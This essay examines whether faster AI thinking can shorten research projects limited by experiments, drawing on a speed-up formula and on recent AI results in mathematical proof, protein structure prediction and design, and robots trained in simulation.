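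*That Alien Message* states that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. At that rate, twenty bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains far more than twenty. But the story also states that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. Nearly all the bits in a picture of an apple are uncorrelated with whether Newton's theory or Einstein's is correct.

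A superintelligence might well invent general relativity as a piece of mathematics, but titotal's argument shows that three frames of video would give it no good reason to believe the theory. A real AI would be in a much better position, because it could read everything physicists have published. It would reach the same limit only when it needed a fact nobody had measured, such as how a new material ages.

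### How much faster thinking can speed things up

Some experiments will therefore remain, and they take time. Suppose experiments take up a fraction e of a project and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes k times faster and the experiments become m times faster, or m times fewer, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1/(e/m + (1 − e)/k).

If experiments take 40% of the time and stay exactly as they were, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 2.5 times faster. The table shows the overall speed-up for such a project:

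| Time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cut to a half | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Cut to a tenth | 10 | 22 | 25 |

In the top row, almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in the speed of thought. After that, only reducing the time spent on experiments makes much difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, but even an infinitely fast car would still leave the hour of shopping. They argue that a fast thinker would notice this and start shortening that hour.

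If a project would take people 30 years, with 40% of that time spent on experiments, an AI that thought infinitely fast would need 12 years. If it could also cut the experiment time to a tenth, it would need a little over one year. To show that an AI would still need 30 years, Sokolsky would have to establish that experiments take up nearly all the time and that better reasoning could barely shorten them.

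The history in *Contra EY* doesn't show that. Sokolsky accepts that people sometimes work quickly, as when Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but replies that such projects rely on decades of earlier work. For entirely new technologies, the essay gives gaps of about 30 years or more between the first version and a useful product. Many of these gaps have little to do with experiments:

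- The essay counts 40 years from Einstein's work on relativity to the atomic bomb. But physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima.
- It counts 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-produced aeroplane. Factories were already building thousands of aircraft a year during the First World War.
- It counts 63 years from an early submarine to one that could sink a warship. A reader objects that for much of that time few people were seriously working on the problem.

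Sokolsky also cites research which found that the density of computer chips had grown at a steady rate since 1971, but only because research effort had risen 18-fold. An AI might face the same diminishing returns. However, the 18-fold rise could reflect harder thinking, slower experiments or both, so it doesn't show how much a better thinker would gain.

The essay's best evidence is about waiting times. A reader with manufacturing experience says that a complex chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to make, even when the specialised machinery already exists. Ten versions, each based on tests of the one before, would take about three to five years, however quickly the designer thought between rounds. An AI could make many versions at once, or find a way to make each one faster, but new machines would take time to build too. Sokolsky's estimate of decades also includes the time needed to replace human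 workers with robots throughout the economy. That is mostly construction, which would take time even if every design worked at the first attempt.

### Mathematics and proteins

Recent work with AI gives some direct evidence, first in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for physical experiments. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a famous problem about waves. The company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*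 (2026) that the proof was in Lean a day after the models found it.

An AI working on a proof can still make thousands of failed attempts, but a computer can check each one without a physical experiment. No time is spent on experiments, so the speed-up from faster thinking has no cap. But a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, is correct but describes a flow that no real fluid could follow.

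Predicting the shapes of proteins relies on experimental data. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals. It can now save a biologist months of experiments on a new protein, but only because it was trained on the results of earlier ones.

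Sokolsky's 2022 essay listed three weaknesses of AlphaFold 2: it gave one fixed shape for each protein, although proteins change shape; it couldn't handle several proteins joined together; and it left out attached molecules such as metals. Sokolsky expected an AI to need decades of laboratory experiments to fill such gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, could predict many structures that contain several proteins, metals and other molecules, although changes of shape remained difficult. It too learned from structures determined in the laboratory, so the archive of these structures evidently contained more information than AlphaFold 2 had extracted.

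Designing a new protein from old data is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to design small proteins that stick to a chosen spot on another protein. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins. It wrote programs that produced shapes to fit them, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the most promising candidates. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 candidates. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of them, or 10.9%, showed signs of binding.

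An 11% success rate is impressive for a general-purpose AI, since a random protein would almost never bind to the right spot. But about nine in ten designs still failed after passing every check on the computer. Parallel testing makes this failure rate tolerable. If every design has an 11% chance, making 26 at once gives a 95% chance that at least one will bind. The laboratory work is then a single round of tests instead of a long series, though it is still a physical trial. A useful drug must also be stable and safe and have the right effect in the body, and each of those needs further tests.

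The designs did much better when they stayed close to known proteins. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that when GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of existing antibodies, 66–70% of the new versions still bound. It also compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, although the targets weren't all the same. In a computer-only test, a newer OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%. But OpenAI cautioned, when describing an earlier protein model, that computer tests of such models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not lead to better results in the real world.

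### Robots that practise in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of thought replacing tests is a robot whose control program, called a policy, learns in simulation. Researchers then run the policy on a real robot without further training. Since late 2025 the results have ranged from complete failure to near-perfect success.

Some of the successes in robotics are striking. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials, consistent with a true success rate of about 68% to 97%. Robots in *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) pushed most objects into place every time and succeeded at a harder repositioning task in 88% of attempts. In 120 real trials each, the best policies in *MolmoB0T* (2026) did significantly better than one trained on a large collection of real demonstrations. The humanoid robot in *FetchMan* (2026) walked to objects in places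 it had never encountered and picked them up 73.3% of the time. In 2022, Sokolsky had written that robots could only perform rehearsed routines on courses people had set up for them.

Policies did much worse on other tasks. The best policy in *AffordSim* (2026) had an average success rate of 25% over four real tasks, and hung a mug on a rack only once in ten attempts. The policy in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) averaged 35%, which was still better than the comparison policies, which had learned from 10 or 50 real demonstrations of each task.

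Much of the difference comes from model error. In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), policies trained on perfect simulated depth images worked reasonably well in simulation but never succeeded on the real robot. Policies trained on images with random noise, meant to prepare them for any kind of imperfection, also scored 0%, because the random noise didn't include the kind that a real depth camera produces. Imitating that camera noise in training raised the success rate to 97.5%.

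A simulation can also fail to show which choices matter. *FetchMan* tested two ways of processing camera images, which succeeded 67% and 42% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the weaker one never completed the full task. *HuGo* (2026) tested the three policies that did best in simulation on each of two tasks, running each policy 15 times on a real robot. The best succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to their simulated scores. Some of the others did noticeably worse, mainly because the real robot followed commands and touched objects differently from the simulated one.

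*Zero-HLM* (2026) compared a policy trained only on real demonstrations with one trained only on simulated ones. Simulation predicted a success rate of 31% for the first policy, which achieved 40% in real trials, and 39% for the second, which achieved 35%. The predictions were off by no more than nine percentage points, but they ranked the policies in the opposite order from the real trials. The real difference of five points could be due to chance, and confirming a difference that small would take roughly 1,500 real trials of each policy.
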